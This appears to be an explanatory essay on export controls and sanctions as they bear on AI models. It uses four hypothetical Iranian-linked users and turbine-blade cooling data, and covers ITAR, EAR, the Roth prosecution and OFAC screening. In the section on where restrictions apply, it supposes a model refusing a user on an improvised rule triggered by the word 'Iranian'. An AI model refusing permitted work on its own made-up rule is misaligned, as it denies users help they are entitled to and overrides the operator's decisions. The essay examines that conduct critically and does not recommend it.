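# Should deployed AI models enforce nationality-based restrictions on information?

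## What nationality-based restrictions on information are, and where a model meets them

Some laws forbid sharing certain technical knowledge with people because of their citizenship, residence, location or employer. Governments use them mainly to keep weapons know-how, and civilian know-how with military uses, away from rival states. The United States does this mainly through two sets of rules. The State Department administers the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which cover defence articles and the technical data about them. The Commerce Department administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Economic sanctions, administered by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), add further restrictions. These rules developed around engineers, universities, banks and shipping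 offices, where someone could ask to see a passport. AI models now answer technical questions for hundreds of millions of people, and it is an open question whether they should enforce these restrictions on their users.

Suppose four people send a model the same request for help designing the cooling channels of a gas-turbine blade. These narrow passages carry air through the blade so that it survives gas hotter than the metal's melting point. Such blades are used in power stations, airliners and fighter jets. Much of the subject is in textbooks, but some of the finer detail may be controlled information, meaning technical data under the ITAR or technology under the EAR that may need a licence to share.

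| Who asks | Citizenship | Permanent residence | Where they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| The green-card holder | Iran | United States | United States |
| The Munich student | Iran | Unstated | Germany |
| The Canadian in Toronto | Canada (born in Iran) | Not needed in Canada | Canada |
| The Tehran user | Unstated | Unstated | Iran, behind a VPN |

A green card is proof of lawful permanent residence in the United States. A VPN routes internet traffic through another country, so that the connection appears to start there. None of the four mentions an employer. The person in Tehran may not be Iranian, and could be a Swiss engineer on a business trip.

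### Citizenship, residence, location, employer and ownership

The word "Iranian" has different meanings in different legal tests, so a person who is Iranian under one test may not be under another, though people might call all four Iranians in casual speech.

Citizenship is legal membership of a state. People can hold several citizenships, and can gain or lose them. This matters under the US deemed export rule. When someone in the United States shows controlled technology to a foreign person there, the law treats the technology as if it had been sent to that person's own country. If the person has ties to more than one country, the EAR and the ITAR differ on which countries count. According to Boston College's *Key Definitions*, a glossary of export terms, the EAR use the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency, while the ITAR use every country where the person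 holds or has ever held citizenship, plus any where they hold permanent residency. Birthplace is separate from citizenship, though people are often citizens of the country where they were born.

Permanent residence, the right to live in a country indefinitely without being its citizen, can matter more than citizenship under export rules. The *Deemed Exports FAQs* from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers the EAR, give the example of an Indian national who is a permanent resident of the United Kingdom and then comes to the United States. Sharing technology with that person counts as a transfer to the UK for as long as the British residency lasts. The ITAR's definition of a "US person", in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), also covers permanent residents and people with protected status, including refugees and asylees.

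Location is the main test in much of sanctions law. The Iran sanctions regulations, published in the eCFR, define Iran as a territory. Their ban on supplying services covers services performed on behalf of a person in Iran and services whose benefit is received there. OFAC's FAQ page, *Iran Sanctions*, adds a test of ordinary residence. A bank need not restrict an account once it is satisfied that the client is not ordinarily resident in Iran. A student who spends the term in Munich and the summer with family in Tehran, for example, can be in Iran without ordinarily living there. The regulations also restrict technology by its intended destination, whoever the recipient is. Nobody in the United States, and no US person anywhere, may release technology to anyone while knowing, or having reason to know, that it is intended for Iran, unless it qualifies as informational material.

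Under export rules, a person's employer can matter even when their own papers are in order. When someone's status is uncertain, the US Bureau of Industry and Security will weigh their family, professional, financial and employment ties, according to its *Deemed exports* page. The page also covers firms in one country that take on someone from a second country who is not a permanent employee. Before sharing controlled US technology with that person, the firm must get any licence it would need to send the technology to the second country.

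Some restrictions depend on who owns a company or where it is headquartered, and they apply to its staff whatever their nationality. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) announced that the company would refuse organisations controlled by owners in places it does not serve, such as China, wherever those organisations operate. The ban includes any business more than half owned by companies headquartered in those places. OFAC's threshold is slightly lower. It blocks, or freezes, a company's property if a blocked person owns 50 percent or more of the company, even when the company itself is on no list. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 covers data centres that give customers remote use of advanced chips. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule depends on whether the customer,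 or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo.

A company can pass one of these tests and fail another. The ITAR definition of a US person includes any company incorporated to do business in the United States. A Delaware subsidiary of a Chinese group is therefore a US person under the ITAR, but Anthropic's terms bar it as a customer.

### Who runs a model, and what reaches it

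A language model is a program, trained on a large body of text, that replies to text it receives. It is "deployed" once it is released for people to use, through a chat page or inside another product. The provider is the company, such as Anthropic or OpenAI, that runs the model and gives people access to it. An operator is an organisation that builds a product on a provider's model and sets instructions for it. For example, a firm that adds an assistant to the design software it sells to engine makers is an operator. The user is the person who types the question.

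Providers publish accounts of how these parties share control. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have, calls Anthropic, operators and users the model's "principals", the parties whose instructions Claude should give weight to. OpenAI has a similar hierarchy in its Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, but calls operators "developers". OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the work subject to both (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

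The model receives the user's messages and the operator's instructions, which the user often cannot see, as text, sometimes with attached files or images. It may also receive stored memory, which consists of notes that the provider's software keeps from earlier conversations. The updated Model Spec has a new subsection on how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people want. The same context can include a remark about where someone grew up. Usually no identity document comes with it, so the model's only evidence of nationality is what users have said about themselves, with nothing to confirm it.

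The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons (Deemed Exports/Reexports)* (2024) show how much information the government seeks before it decides about one person. An employer applying for a licence must send legible copies of the person's passport, visa and work authorisation. BIS also asks for the person's place of birth, every citizenship and permanent residency held outside the United States, and a résumé covering schools, jobs, research and military service, with any gaps explained. Each application may name only one foreign person, and BIS returns any that name more.

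The four users may reveal different things about themselves in a chat. The green-card holder might write "I'm Iranian and I'm stuck on my thesis" without mentioning the card, since few people state their immigration status when asking for help with heat transfer. The Munich student might write in German. The Canadian may have mentioned a childhood in Isfahan three weeks earlier, in a conversation about cooking, and the memory feature kept it. The user in Tehran, the only one of the four actually in Iran, sends just the request, which gives no hint of where they are.

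Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that export rules depend on the recipient's nationality and location, that a model has no reliable access to either, and that users can also falsify their location and hide who they are. Operators can sometimes supply information the model lacks. A turbine manufacturer, for example, may have checked every employee's papers at hiring, and can write in its instructions that all users of its assistant have clearance for the work, though the model still cannot inspect the papers itself.

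### Three places to apply a restriction

A restriction can take effect at the account, in the software around the model, or in the model's reply. Different information is available at each of these points.

At the account level, the provider decides who may use its models at all. Anthropic's rules on regions and ownership apply here. At sign-up, a provider can ask for a phone number, a payment card, a company registration or, in principle, a passport. But it does not yet know what the customer will ask the model, so a refusal blocks every use, from questions about turbine blades to requests for a birthday poem.

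Other software around the model controls what passes in and out. Some of it restricts access, for instance by network address or by a mark on the account, and some scans prompts and answers to block certain kinds of content. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) describes such a system, with safeguards against misuse of the model for cyberattack and other purposes, and monitoring for which the company keeps customer data for 30 days. Those safeguards target kinds of request. A filter could in principle also take account of who is asking, for example by blocking detailed blade design for any account without a "verified US person" mark. It would be only as reliable as the mark and the content detector.

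The last place is the conversation itself, where the model answers, answers in part or declines. The model may be applying an operator's instruction, such as to discuss engine design only with users the operator has marked as cleared. If there is no instruction, the model may apply an improvised rule, connecting the word "Iranian" in a message with what its training data contained about export law and withholding the answer based on its own reading of the rules.

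Current provider policy leaves room for a model to do this. Askell and Carlsmith write that Anthropic generally prefers cultivating good judgment to imposing strict rules. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says the company wants its models to exercise judgment in situations that their instructions do not explicitly address. Neither passage is about nationality, and parts of Anthropic's document weigh against enforcement. It lists as failures refusing a reasonable request over possible but highly unlikely harms, assuming bad intent unnecessarily, and judging a request harmful because of "superficial features". A user's stated nationality might be such a feature, or it might determine whether sharing the information is legal. Askell and Carlsmith also write that Anthropic can see legal and regulatory considerations that a single conversation may not reveal,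 which is a reason for the company to decide such cases in advance rather than leave them to the model as it responds.

The three places are connected because the provider trains the model, builds or buys the filters and opens the accounts, so a model's refusal is in some sense the provider's too. They can still produce conflicting results. A model may refuse a user because of where she said she was born, even though her employer has checked her passport, or it may fully answer someone whom a sign-up check should have stopped.

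### Why 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to block access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside or outside the country, including its own staff. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for all customers. The Commerce Department withdrew the requirement on 30 June, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). By then the law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, had already advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed controls to evaluate users' nationality.

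Whether a model should enforce such a restriction depends on three questions. The first is whether the law requires anyone to keep a model's answers from particular people. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls it unsettled whether a provider has "exported" anything when a foreign national sends a prompt and gets a reply. The second is whether anyone can enforce the restriction correctly, which requires judging both the information and the person. Just Security says that judging the information alone takes hours of expert work. The third is who should enforce the restriction, if someone must. It could be the provider at sign-up, the software around the model, or the model itself, which has only the text it is given.

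## How US export law restricts sharing technical knowledge with foreign nationals

An engineer in the United States may explain most technical subjects to anyone, of any nationality, without asking the government. She needs a licence only when several conditions hold at once, and half of them concern the information alone. One line covers the test under both the ITAR and the EAR:

> Licence needed = (technical data or technology) AND (not public) AND (on a control list) AND (sent abroad OR released to a foreign person) AND (licence required for the country that counts) AND (no exemption)

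If any bracketed condition is false, she needs no licence. Nationality does not affect the first three conditions. For the later ones, it helps determine who is a foreign person, which country counts and, sometimes, whether an exemption applies. A company lawyer can therefore clear a public document for every reader without knowing who they are, but must classify a document before properly barring a reader for being Iranian.

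The EAR also cover technology that appears on no control list, which is designated EAR99. Most of it can be shared without a licence, though embargoes and bans on particular uses or recipients can still require one. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* warns readers not to confuse being "subject to the EAR" with needing a licence.

### Technical data and technology

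The ITAR apply to defence articles, which are the items on the United States Munitions List. The eCFR's *Technical data* defines technical data as information required to design, develop, produce, manufacture, operate, repair, test or modify such an article. The rest of the text, reproduced on the website CustomsMobile, gives blueprints, drawings, photographs and instructions as examples. The definition excludes general scientific, mathematical and engineering principles commonly taught in schools and universities. The reason a turbine blade needs cooling is such a principle, but the dimensions of the cooling channels in a particular fighter engine are not.

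"Technology" under the EAR is information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul or refurbishing of an item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) adopted the current wording partly to bring its terms closer to the ITAR's. Many entries on the Commerce Department's list cover only "required" technology, meaning the portion peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled level of performance. For example, if an entry covers blades that work in gas above a certain temperature, information on how cooling lets them withstand that temperature is required technology, but information on how to machine a type of blade root that cooler engines also use probably is not, even if both appear in the same document.

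The two sets of rules do not normally overlap, because the EAR exclude whatever the State Department exclusively controls. A careful exporter therefore checks the Munitions List before the Commerce list. If it is unclear which rules apply, the exporter can ask the State Department for a formal decision, and can also ask BIS to classify an item or give an advisory opinion.

### Published information and fundamental research

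The Bureau of Industry and Security's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) do not control information available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". This includes information available through open libraries, subscriptions that anyone can buy, public conferences and websites open to the public. It also includes a manuscript submitted to a journal, provided the author intends it to become public if the journal accepts it. An engineer can therefore send a draft paper on blade cooling to a foreign reviewer before publication.

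Certain encryption software stays under export control even when it is on the open internet. So do computer files that a 3D printer or machine tool could use directly to make the frame or receiver of a firearm.

The ITAR's counterpart, "public domain", is narrower. The University of Washington's *Public Domain (ITAR)* lists books, periodicals, patents, websites without access controls, open conferences in the United States, and other releases authorised by the US government. The EAR, by contrast, accept a public conference in any country. The University of Nevada, Reno's *Publicly available, public domain, and open source* also notes that the regimes differ in how information can become public. The State Department has long maintained that a person needs government approval before putting ITAR technical data into the public domain, so a leaked drawing cannot safely be treated as public just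 because it appears in search results.

Universities rely heavily on a separate exclusion for fundamental research. The EAR define this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The results of such research fall outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish them. A thesis on heat transfer in blades would usually qualify. Another exclusion usually covers material that a university teaches in a catalogue course.

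The exclusion has limits that catch people out:

- It covers what comes out of the research and not everything that goes in. If an engine maker lends a laboratory its proprietary blade drawings, the drawings remain controlled even when the laboratory's own findings are free.
- A sponsor may review a paper to protect a patent or to remove its own proprietary information. If the researchers or their institution decide to keep the results themselves restricted, those results become subject to the EAR.
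- The regulation counts a bar on non-citizens taking part as a specific national security control. Researchers who work under such a control must satisfy it, and be free to publish, before their results qualify. A general reminder in the contract that export laws exist does not have this effect.

According to Stony Brook University's *Regulatory Definitions of Publicly Available, Public Domain, and Published Overview*, sending public information to an embargoed country may require a licence under sanctions law, even though the export rules do not apply to that information. Sanctions law has its own exemptions and may lead to a different result from the export rules.

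### The list entry for turbine blades

The eCFR's *The Commerce Control List* identifies each entry by an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. The one that matters most for turbine cooling is 9E003, where 9 stands for propulsion and E for technology. It is far more specific than "jet engines" or "turbine blades". Among other things, it covers technology required to develop or produce:

- cooled blades designed for a gas temperature of 1,420 °C or more, measured at the blade's leading edge under specified conditions;
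- uncooled blades designed for 1,100 °C or more;
- blades cast from certain alloys that survive for more than 400 hours at 1,000 °C under a stress of 200 megapascals.

A separate paragraph covers the manufacture of cooling holes in these high-performance parts. It combines three measurements: the hole's smallest cross-sectional area, the angle at which it enters the surface, and a "hole shape ratio". With *L* for the length of the hole's axis and *A* for the smallest area, the ratio is

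*L* / √*A*

For example, a hole might widen towards its exit and have a smallest area of 0.40 square millimetres and an entry angle of 20 degrees. At that angle, the paragraph applies if the area is below 0.45 square millimetres and the ratio exceeds 4.52. If the hole is 3.0 millimetres long, its ratio is about 4.74, so the technology for making it is on the list. At 2.8 millimetres, the ratio would be about 4.43, and this part of the list would not cover the technology. A person could not tell the two holes apart by looking at the blade, and a question that omits the dimensions does not contain enough information to classify the answer.

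The origin of a technology can matter as much as its dimensions. Technology for an engine's hot section, the part exposed to burning gas, falls under the ITAR if someone designed it specifically for military use or developed it mainly with Defense Department money. It falls under the EAR once a company has applied it to a commercial aircraft engine programme, and an exporter may have to prove this with documents. Software specially designed to lay out the internal cooling passages of aircraft engine blades has its own entry, 9D004.

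Controls on this technology also apply abroad. Most foreign products and technology are exempt from the EAR if their share of US content is below a de minimis level. Most of the engine technology in 9E003, including the data for cooled blades, has no such level. If a German firm uses controlled US blade data in preparing its own drawings, the drawings are subject to the EAR however little of that data they contain.

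### Release and the foreign person

Controlled information can be exported in two ways. Someone can send it out of the country, in which case the destination matters regardless of who receives it. Someone can also release it to a foreign person, even inside the United States.

Under the EAR, a release occurs when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals technology, or when people exchange technology with a foreign person orally or in writing. Inspection counts only if it reveals technology, so a visitor who walks past a finished engine and learns nothing about its design has received none, though one who studies a cutaway blade may have. CustomsMobile's *Release* gives a similar ITAR definition, which also covers using a password or decryption key to let a foreign person see technical data. Sending an encrypted file is not an export under the EAR if the company meets the conditions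 on end-to-end encryption and storage. Lawyers still disagree about how these definitions, which were written for people and files, apply to a model's answers.

Green-card holders and protected refugees are not foreign persons under the ITAR. The definition in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) does include foreign governments and international organisations. The EAR classify individuals the same way, and they do not count sharing technology within the United States with someone who is not a foreign person as an export, whatever their citizenship.

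### Which country counts

The regimes differ most in which citizenships they count. Under the EAR, only a person's latest citizenship or permanent residency counts, while under the ITAR text that CustomsMobile reproduces, every earlier citizenship counts too.

Someone who grew up as an Iranian citizen and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian under the EAR, but as both Canadian and Iranian under the ITAR. The ITAR treatment stays the same even if the person formally gave up Iranian citizenship or moved to Canada at the age of two.

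The EAR rule can also disadvantage a person from a friendly country. Under Bureau of Industry and Security guidance, a Canadian who becomes a permanent resident of China counts as Chinese.

It is less clear whether country of birth matters. The University of Pittsburgh's trade compliance office tells staff that the State Department considers it as well as citizenship, but the regulation itself refers only to citizenship and permanent residency. The two interpretations usually lead to the same result, though they differ for someone who was born in Tehran to Swiss parents and never acquired Iranian citizenship.

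The same difference applies when someone in Germany shares controlled US technology with a person from a third country, which the law treats as a reexport to that person's country. Under *22 C.F.R. § 120.51*, the ITAR's broader rule also covers releases abroad, so a citizenship given up long ago still counts.

The EAR relax this restriction considerably for foreign companies with mixed workforces. A company that may lawfully hold the technology can share it with a regular employee from a third country if it meets one of several sets of conditions. One set requires the company to screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with countries under a US arms embargo, such as regular travel to those countries, a home or continuing business ties there, or a salary from there. Under the regulation, nationality "does not, in and of itself, prohibit access" to the technology, but an employee with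 such contacts is presumed to pose a risk. The screening therefore focuses on what employees do and whom they deal with, and it requires an employer who can ask them.

### Licences and exemptions

Once an exporter has identified the entry and the country, they check whether the EAR requires a licence for that combination. Each entry lists its reasons for control, and a published chart shows which countries each reason affects. Entry 9E003 is controlled for national security and anti-terrorism reasons, and much of its engine technology is also subject to a "significant items" control. Together, these controls require a licence for nearly every country, including Germany, but not for Canada.

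The EAR also contain licence exceptions, which let exporters send some listed items to trusted countries without applying for a licence, but these are of little use for hot-section technology. The usual exception for technology going to friendly countries does not apply to anything in 9E003, and the exception for strategic trade with close allies excludes the cooled-blade technology.

The ITAR generally requires authorisation to share technical data with any foreign country, including allies. There are exemptions, including for some transfers to approved companies in Australia and the United Kingdom. Section 126.1 lists countries, including Iran, China and North Korea, for which the State Department normally refuses licences and most exemptions are unavailable. Because the ITAR counts every past citizenship, this policy of refusal can apply to a Canadian engineer who was once an Iranian citizen.

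### The four users

To apply the whole test to the four users from the previous section, suppose that a human engineer working in Ohio for a US engine maker answers all four requests. This leaves AI aside for now. The textbook answer explains standard methods of blade cooling. The unpublished answer gives proprietary design data for a blade that works in gas above 1,420 °C. In the commercial column, the data is for an airliner engine and falls under entry 9E003. In the military column, it is for a fighter engine and falls under the ITAR.

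| Who asks | Textbook blade cooling (EAR and ITAR) | Unpublished commercial data (EAR) | Unpublished military data (ITAR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The green-card holder, in the US | No licence | No licence: not a foreign person | No licence: not a foreign person |
| The Munich student, an Iranian citizen | No licence | Licence needed: Germany counts as the destination, and Iran also counts unless the student has since gained permanent residency elsewhere | Licence needed: Germany and Iran both count, and refusal is the normal policy for Iran |
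| The Canadian in Toronto, born in Iran | No licence | No licence: Canada is the only country that counts | Licence needed: Canada counts, and so does Iran if the person ever held its citizenship |
| The Tehran user, nationality unstated | No licence under these rules, but sanctions need a separate check | Licence needed because the data goes to Iran | Licence needed because the data goes to Iran, and refusal is the normal policy |

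The green-card holder may receive everything in the table despite being an Iranian citizen. The Canadian, who is not described as an Iranian citizen, may receive the commercial data, but the policy of refusal may apply to the military data because of a citizenship they perhaps lost in childhood. Nationality makes no difference for the user in Tehran, where a Swiss engineer on a business trip gets the same result as a lifelong resident.

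If the Munich student has gained permanent residency in Germany since becoming an Iranian citizen, only Germany counts under the EAR. The engineer still needs a licence, because 9E003 requires one for Germany, but the government would be judging an export to an ally rather than an embargoed state. Under the ITAR, Iran would still count despite the student's German residency.

These outcomes could differ if other restrictions apply. A government contract can limit a project to US citizens, which would exclude the green-card holder even though export law does not. The outcome can also change if a party is on a restricted list or if the knowledge is for a barred use, such as missile development.

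### Civil and criminal penalties

Civil liability under these rules is strict, which means an agency does not have to show that the sender knew the rule or meant to break it. An honest mistake about someone's citizenship is not a complete defence. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld strict liability for civil export penalties in *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993). The maximum civil fine is more than $370,000 per violation under the EAR and more than $1.2 million under the ITAR, or twice the value of the transaction if that is greater. The agencies can also take away a company's right to export. In practice they weigh the circumstances and are more lenient with companies that report their own violations.

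A violation is a crime only if it is willful. Both regimes allow up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million for each criminal violation. A central issue in the best-known prosecution of an academic under these laws was what a person must know to act willfully.

### The case of John Roth

John Reece Roth was an electrical engineering professor at the University of Tennessee in Knoxville and a published authority on plasma, a gas made of electrically charged particles. He also owned a minority stake in Atmospheric Glow Technologies, a company that his former student Daniel Sherman helped run. In 2004 the US Air Force contracted the company to develop plasma actuators, devices that can influence the airflow over a wing, for small military drones. The facts that follow come from the Sixth Circuit's opinion in Roth's appeal, *United States v. Roth* (2011).

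Roth had plenty of notice that the work was sensitive. Sherman told him what type of Air Force funding would pay for it, and Roth knew that type implied export controls. For the second phase, he signed a subcontract acknowledging the controls. The contract documents also incorporated rules that barred foreign nationals from the project.

He nevertheless proposed two graduate assistants, an American named Truman Bonds and a Chinese citizen named Xin Dai. When Sherman objected, they agreed that Bonds would handle the controlled data at the company and Dai would work at the university without it. The division broke down, and Dai gained access to the weekly reports. Dai also worked with the Force Stand, an apparatus built to test the actuators. An Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar, had access to it several times.

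When Roth proposed that Nourgostar replace Dai, Sherman objected again, and Roth took the matter to the university's export control officer, Robin Witherspoon. He told her that the subject of the research was in the public domain. She concluded that the project's data was controlled and warned him not to take any of it on his upcoming trip to China. Despite her warning, he traveled there in May 2006 with a paper report, a flash drive holding more reports, and a laptop containing a related weapons proposal. Nobody opened the electronic files during the trip, but Roth had Dai send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email address.

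A grand jury indicted Roth and the company in May 2008. Roth faced 17 counts: one of conspiracy, 15 of exporting defence articles and services without a licence, and one of wire fraud. A trial jury convicted him on all 17 that September. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison. The Justice Department's *Retired University Professor Sentenced* reports that two years of supervised release were to follow. The Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *University professor is Arms Control Act violator* calls his conviction the first for a deemed export. Roth began his sentence in 2012, after his appeals failed, and left prison in February 2015.

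On appeal he argued that the data was not yet military, because the project would test the actuators on a commercially available aircraft before a military one. The judges disagreed because the regulations cover information required for design and development as well as production. The project's final aim was a military drone, so its early data was already technical data. The opinion uses old section numbers, which the State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2022) later reorganised.

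Roth's other main argument was that proving willfulness required the government to show he knew the items were on the Munitions List. The court held that he only had to know his conduct was unlawful. Several other appeals courts had taken the same view, although the Eighth Circuit had approved a jury instruction that seemed to demand more. The judges in Roth's case added that exporting defence articles takes educated people with unusual access to military systems, so an ordinary citizen would not do it by accident, as one might commit a tax offence. Export Law Blog reported that Roth raised the point unsuccessfully in a petition to the Supreme Court.

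Under the jury instruction that the court upheld, people also do not act willfully if they act negligently, by accident or in the good-faith belief that their conduct is lawful. This was difficult for Roth to argue because he had received several warnings, from his colleague, from his university and in his contract. A professor who had misread the rules without any warning would have had a strong defence to the criminal charges, though not to a civil penalty.

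The law allowed Dai and Nourgostar to read everything Roth had published about plasma and airflow, and to work with him on open research in the same field. Roth's mistake was to treat the project's unpublished data as public because its subject was public. A professor who kept all Chinese and Iranian students away from drones would make the opposite mistake of treating a whole subject as closed because some of its data is controlled, and would exclude people whom the law does not exclude.

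### Technology control plans

Universities and firms try to prevent unauthorized access to controlled information with a technology control plan, a written set of rules for one project or site. The plan usually identifies the controlled items by their entries on the export control lists, names the people cleared to use them and records the basis for clearing each person. It also sets out barriers such as locked rooms, badges, restricted folders and rules for visitors and travel. Staff receive a briefing and sign a statement that they understand the plan. Someone, often the export control officer, checks that they follow it and updates the list of cleared people when staff join or leave.

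Under such a plan, the engine maker in the example might put the design data for the hottest blades in a folder that only eight named engineers can open. The green-card holder could be one of the eight. An Iranian colleague on a work visa could be included only if the company obtained a licence, but could still work on the published heat-transfer models. The company can then employ both, and their colleagues don't have to make a legal judgement each time someone asks a question.

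The EAR include a version of this in the rules for foreign employers described above. A company relying on the screening conditions must have a technology security or clearance plan, obtain a non-disclosure agreement from the employee, and keep its screening records for five years or for as long as the employee works there, whichever is longer. It must show the plan and records to BIS on request.

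Plans fail when nobody enforces them. Roth's project had the outline of a plan in the agreement to keep Dai at the university and the controlled data at the company, but nothing stopped the weekly reports from reaching him. A plan also depends on earlier legal work to classify the documents and check people's nationalities.

### How other countries draw the line

Other governments worry about the same transfers, but several of them make nationality less important than the United States does.

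Japan's Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act relies mainly on residence. Before 2022, a foreign researcher who had lived in Japan for six months or worked for an employer there generally counted as a resident, and sharing controlled technology with them inside the country needed no licence. On 1 May 2022, the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry extended the licence requirement to sharing with residents under strong foreign influence, including those who work for a foreign government or company, receive a large part of their income from a foreign government, or act on its instructions. The test also applies to Japanese citizens, so it may cover a Japanese professor on a foreign government's payroll but not an Iranian researcher with no such ties.

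Australia has moved closer to the American model. Its Defence Trade Controls Amendment Act 2024 made it an offence to supply certain controlled technology without a permit to anyone in Australia who is neither an Australian citizen nor a permanent resident. The Act exempts citizens and permanent residents of listed partner countries, and it has an exception for fundamental research.

The United Kingdom applies nationality rules earlier than the United States does. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, many foreign students and researchers need a certificate from the Foreign Office before they can get a visa for advanced work in sensitive subjects. Citizens of EU countries, the United States, Japan and several other states are exempt. Officials vet the applicant and the proposed research before the person arrives, so professors do not have to do so when they teach.

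The EU's dual-use regulation, Regulation 2021/821, has no general deemed export rule. It controls sending listed technology out of the EU, including by email or by making it available online to people outside. Its separate rules on technical assistance can cover help given within the EU to a temporary visitor who resides elsewhere, whatever their citizenship, but only for certain weapons-related or military uses. A German engineer would not need an export licence under this regulation to show listed German blade data to the Iranian student who lives in Munich, although EU sanctions and German law might still restrict the disclosure. If the data came from the United States, the EAR would apply to it in Munich as well, and the student's Iranian citizenship could matter again.

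## How sanctions screening works and what it exempts

Export rules depend first on what the information is and then on who will receive it, whereas sanctions mostly start with the recipient. Sanctions can forbid nearly all dealings with certain people and places, so a US company may break the law by helping a customer subject to them with something as ordinary as a cover letter.

Most cases depend on whether the customer is on a government list, is owned by someone who is, or is in an embargoed place or ordinarily lives in one. Citizenship rarely matters, although Cuba is a partial exception. The Munich student, an Iranian citizen who isn't on any list, would normally pass all these checks, while a Swiss engineer on a business trip to Tehran would fail the location check.

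### Listed people and the companies they own

OFAC's main list is the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List, or SDN List. Despite its name, it covers people of any nationality, as well as companies, ships and aircraft. US persons must freeze any property they hold that belongs to a listed party, and generally need a licence to provide services to that party.

OFAC lists people individually. The additions in its *Iran-related Designations* (2026), dated 23 November, include eight Iranians, five of whom OFAC linked to currency exchange companies. Other Iranians are not added to the list just because they share that nationality. People with passports from countries friendlier to the United States can also be listed. One of the men in OFAC's *Iran-related and Counter Terrorism Designations* (2026), published in September, lives in Dubai and has both Iraqi and Canadian passports.

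OFAC's 50 percent rule also blocks an unlisted company if listed parties together own at least half of it. In OFAC's example, a company is blocked if two listed people each own 25 percent, even if OFAC listed them under different sanctions programmes.

Suppose a turbine-parts firm has three owners. Two are on the SDN List and hold 30 and 20 percent, and an unlisted investor holds the other 50. The listed owners together hold 50 percent, so the firm is blocked. If one of them genuinely sells one percentage point to the investor, their total falls to 49 and the rule no longer applies. The rule is based on ownership rather than control, so a listed chief executive with no shares does not trigger it. Searching the list for the firm's name would find nothing whether or not the firm is blocked, so the screener needs its ownership records.

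### Ordinary residence, and the exception for Cuba

Whether the Iran sanctions apply to a customer depends mainly on where the customer is or ordinarily lives. No fixed number of days separates a resident from a visitor, so a company has to judge residence from evidence such as a home address, a job or the length of a stay.

The Cuban rules are older and apply to people because they are Cuban nationals. Under eCFR's *Cuban Assets Control Regulations*, US persons may not deal in property in which Cuba or a Cuban national has had any interest since 8 July 1963, unless an exemption or licence applies. "National" includes every Cuban citizen and, with narrow exceptions, anyone who has lived permanently in Cuba since that date, but not people who have only travelled there. A Cuban citizen who has lived in Madrid for twenty years is therefore blocked by default, unlike an Iranian citizen living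 there.

A general licence, a standing permission that nobody has to apply for, then unblocks Cubans who have taken up permanent residence outside Cuba. It excludes certain officials and senior Communist Party members, according to the text on the legal reference site FindLaw. The US company must first obtain evidence of residence, such as a passport or residence card from another country. If the person has no such document, the company may accept proof of two years' unbroken residence in one other country, or a sworn statement that the person does not intend to return to Cuba.

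Cubans in the United States qualify if they are citizens or permanent residents, or are lawfully present and intend to stay permanently. Those on temporary visas do not qualify and rely on a narrower licence for travellers. So whether Cubans qualify also usually depends on where they live, but the company must first collect documents from those living in third countries. A separate Cuba programme that President Trump created in May 2026 left these rules in effect, according to OFAC's *What does Executive Order (E.O.) 14404 of May 1, 2026* (2026).

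### How a name becomes a match

Screening usually begins at sign-up. A bank may collect a full name, date of birth, address and passport number. An online service may have only a name, an email address and an IP address. Software compares the name with the sanctions lists and usually checks it again when OFAC updates them.

Suppose the Canadian in Toronto is named Mohammed Abbasi. One of the men OFAC added in November is Mohammad Hossein Abbasi. An exact search would not match the two names, so screening software uses fuzzy matching, which scores how similar names are.

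OFAC's *Sanctions List Search Tool*, a guide to the agency's free search page, describes two methods. The first, called Jaro-Winkler, compares spelling. For two words with *a* and *b* letters, it counts the letters *m* that match in nearly the same position. It also counts *t*, which is half the number of matching letters that appear in a different order. The basic similarity is

*J* = (*m*/*a* + *m*/*b* + (*m* − *t*)/*m*) / 3

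A second step rewards words that begin alike. If the first *p* letters are identical, up to a maximum of four, then

*Score* = *J* + 0.1 × *p* × (1 − *J*)

"Mohammed" and "Mohammad" have eight letters each, and seven match in order. This gives *J* = (7/8 + 7/8 + 7/7) / 3, or about 0.917. The shared opening letters raise the score to 0.95, or 95 out of 100. "Abbasi" scores 100.

The second method, Soundex, compares names by how they sound. It keeps a word's first letter, drops the vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits. "Mohammed" and "Mohammad" both become M530, but so does "Mahmoud", a different name.

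OFAC's tool compares names both whole and part by part, and returns the higher score. In January 2021, the agency added a third algorithm to the existing two, according to *What is the difference between the previous version of Sanctions List Search*.

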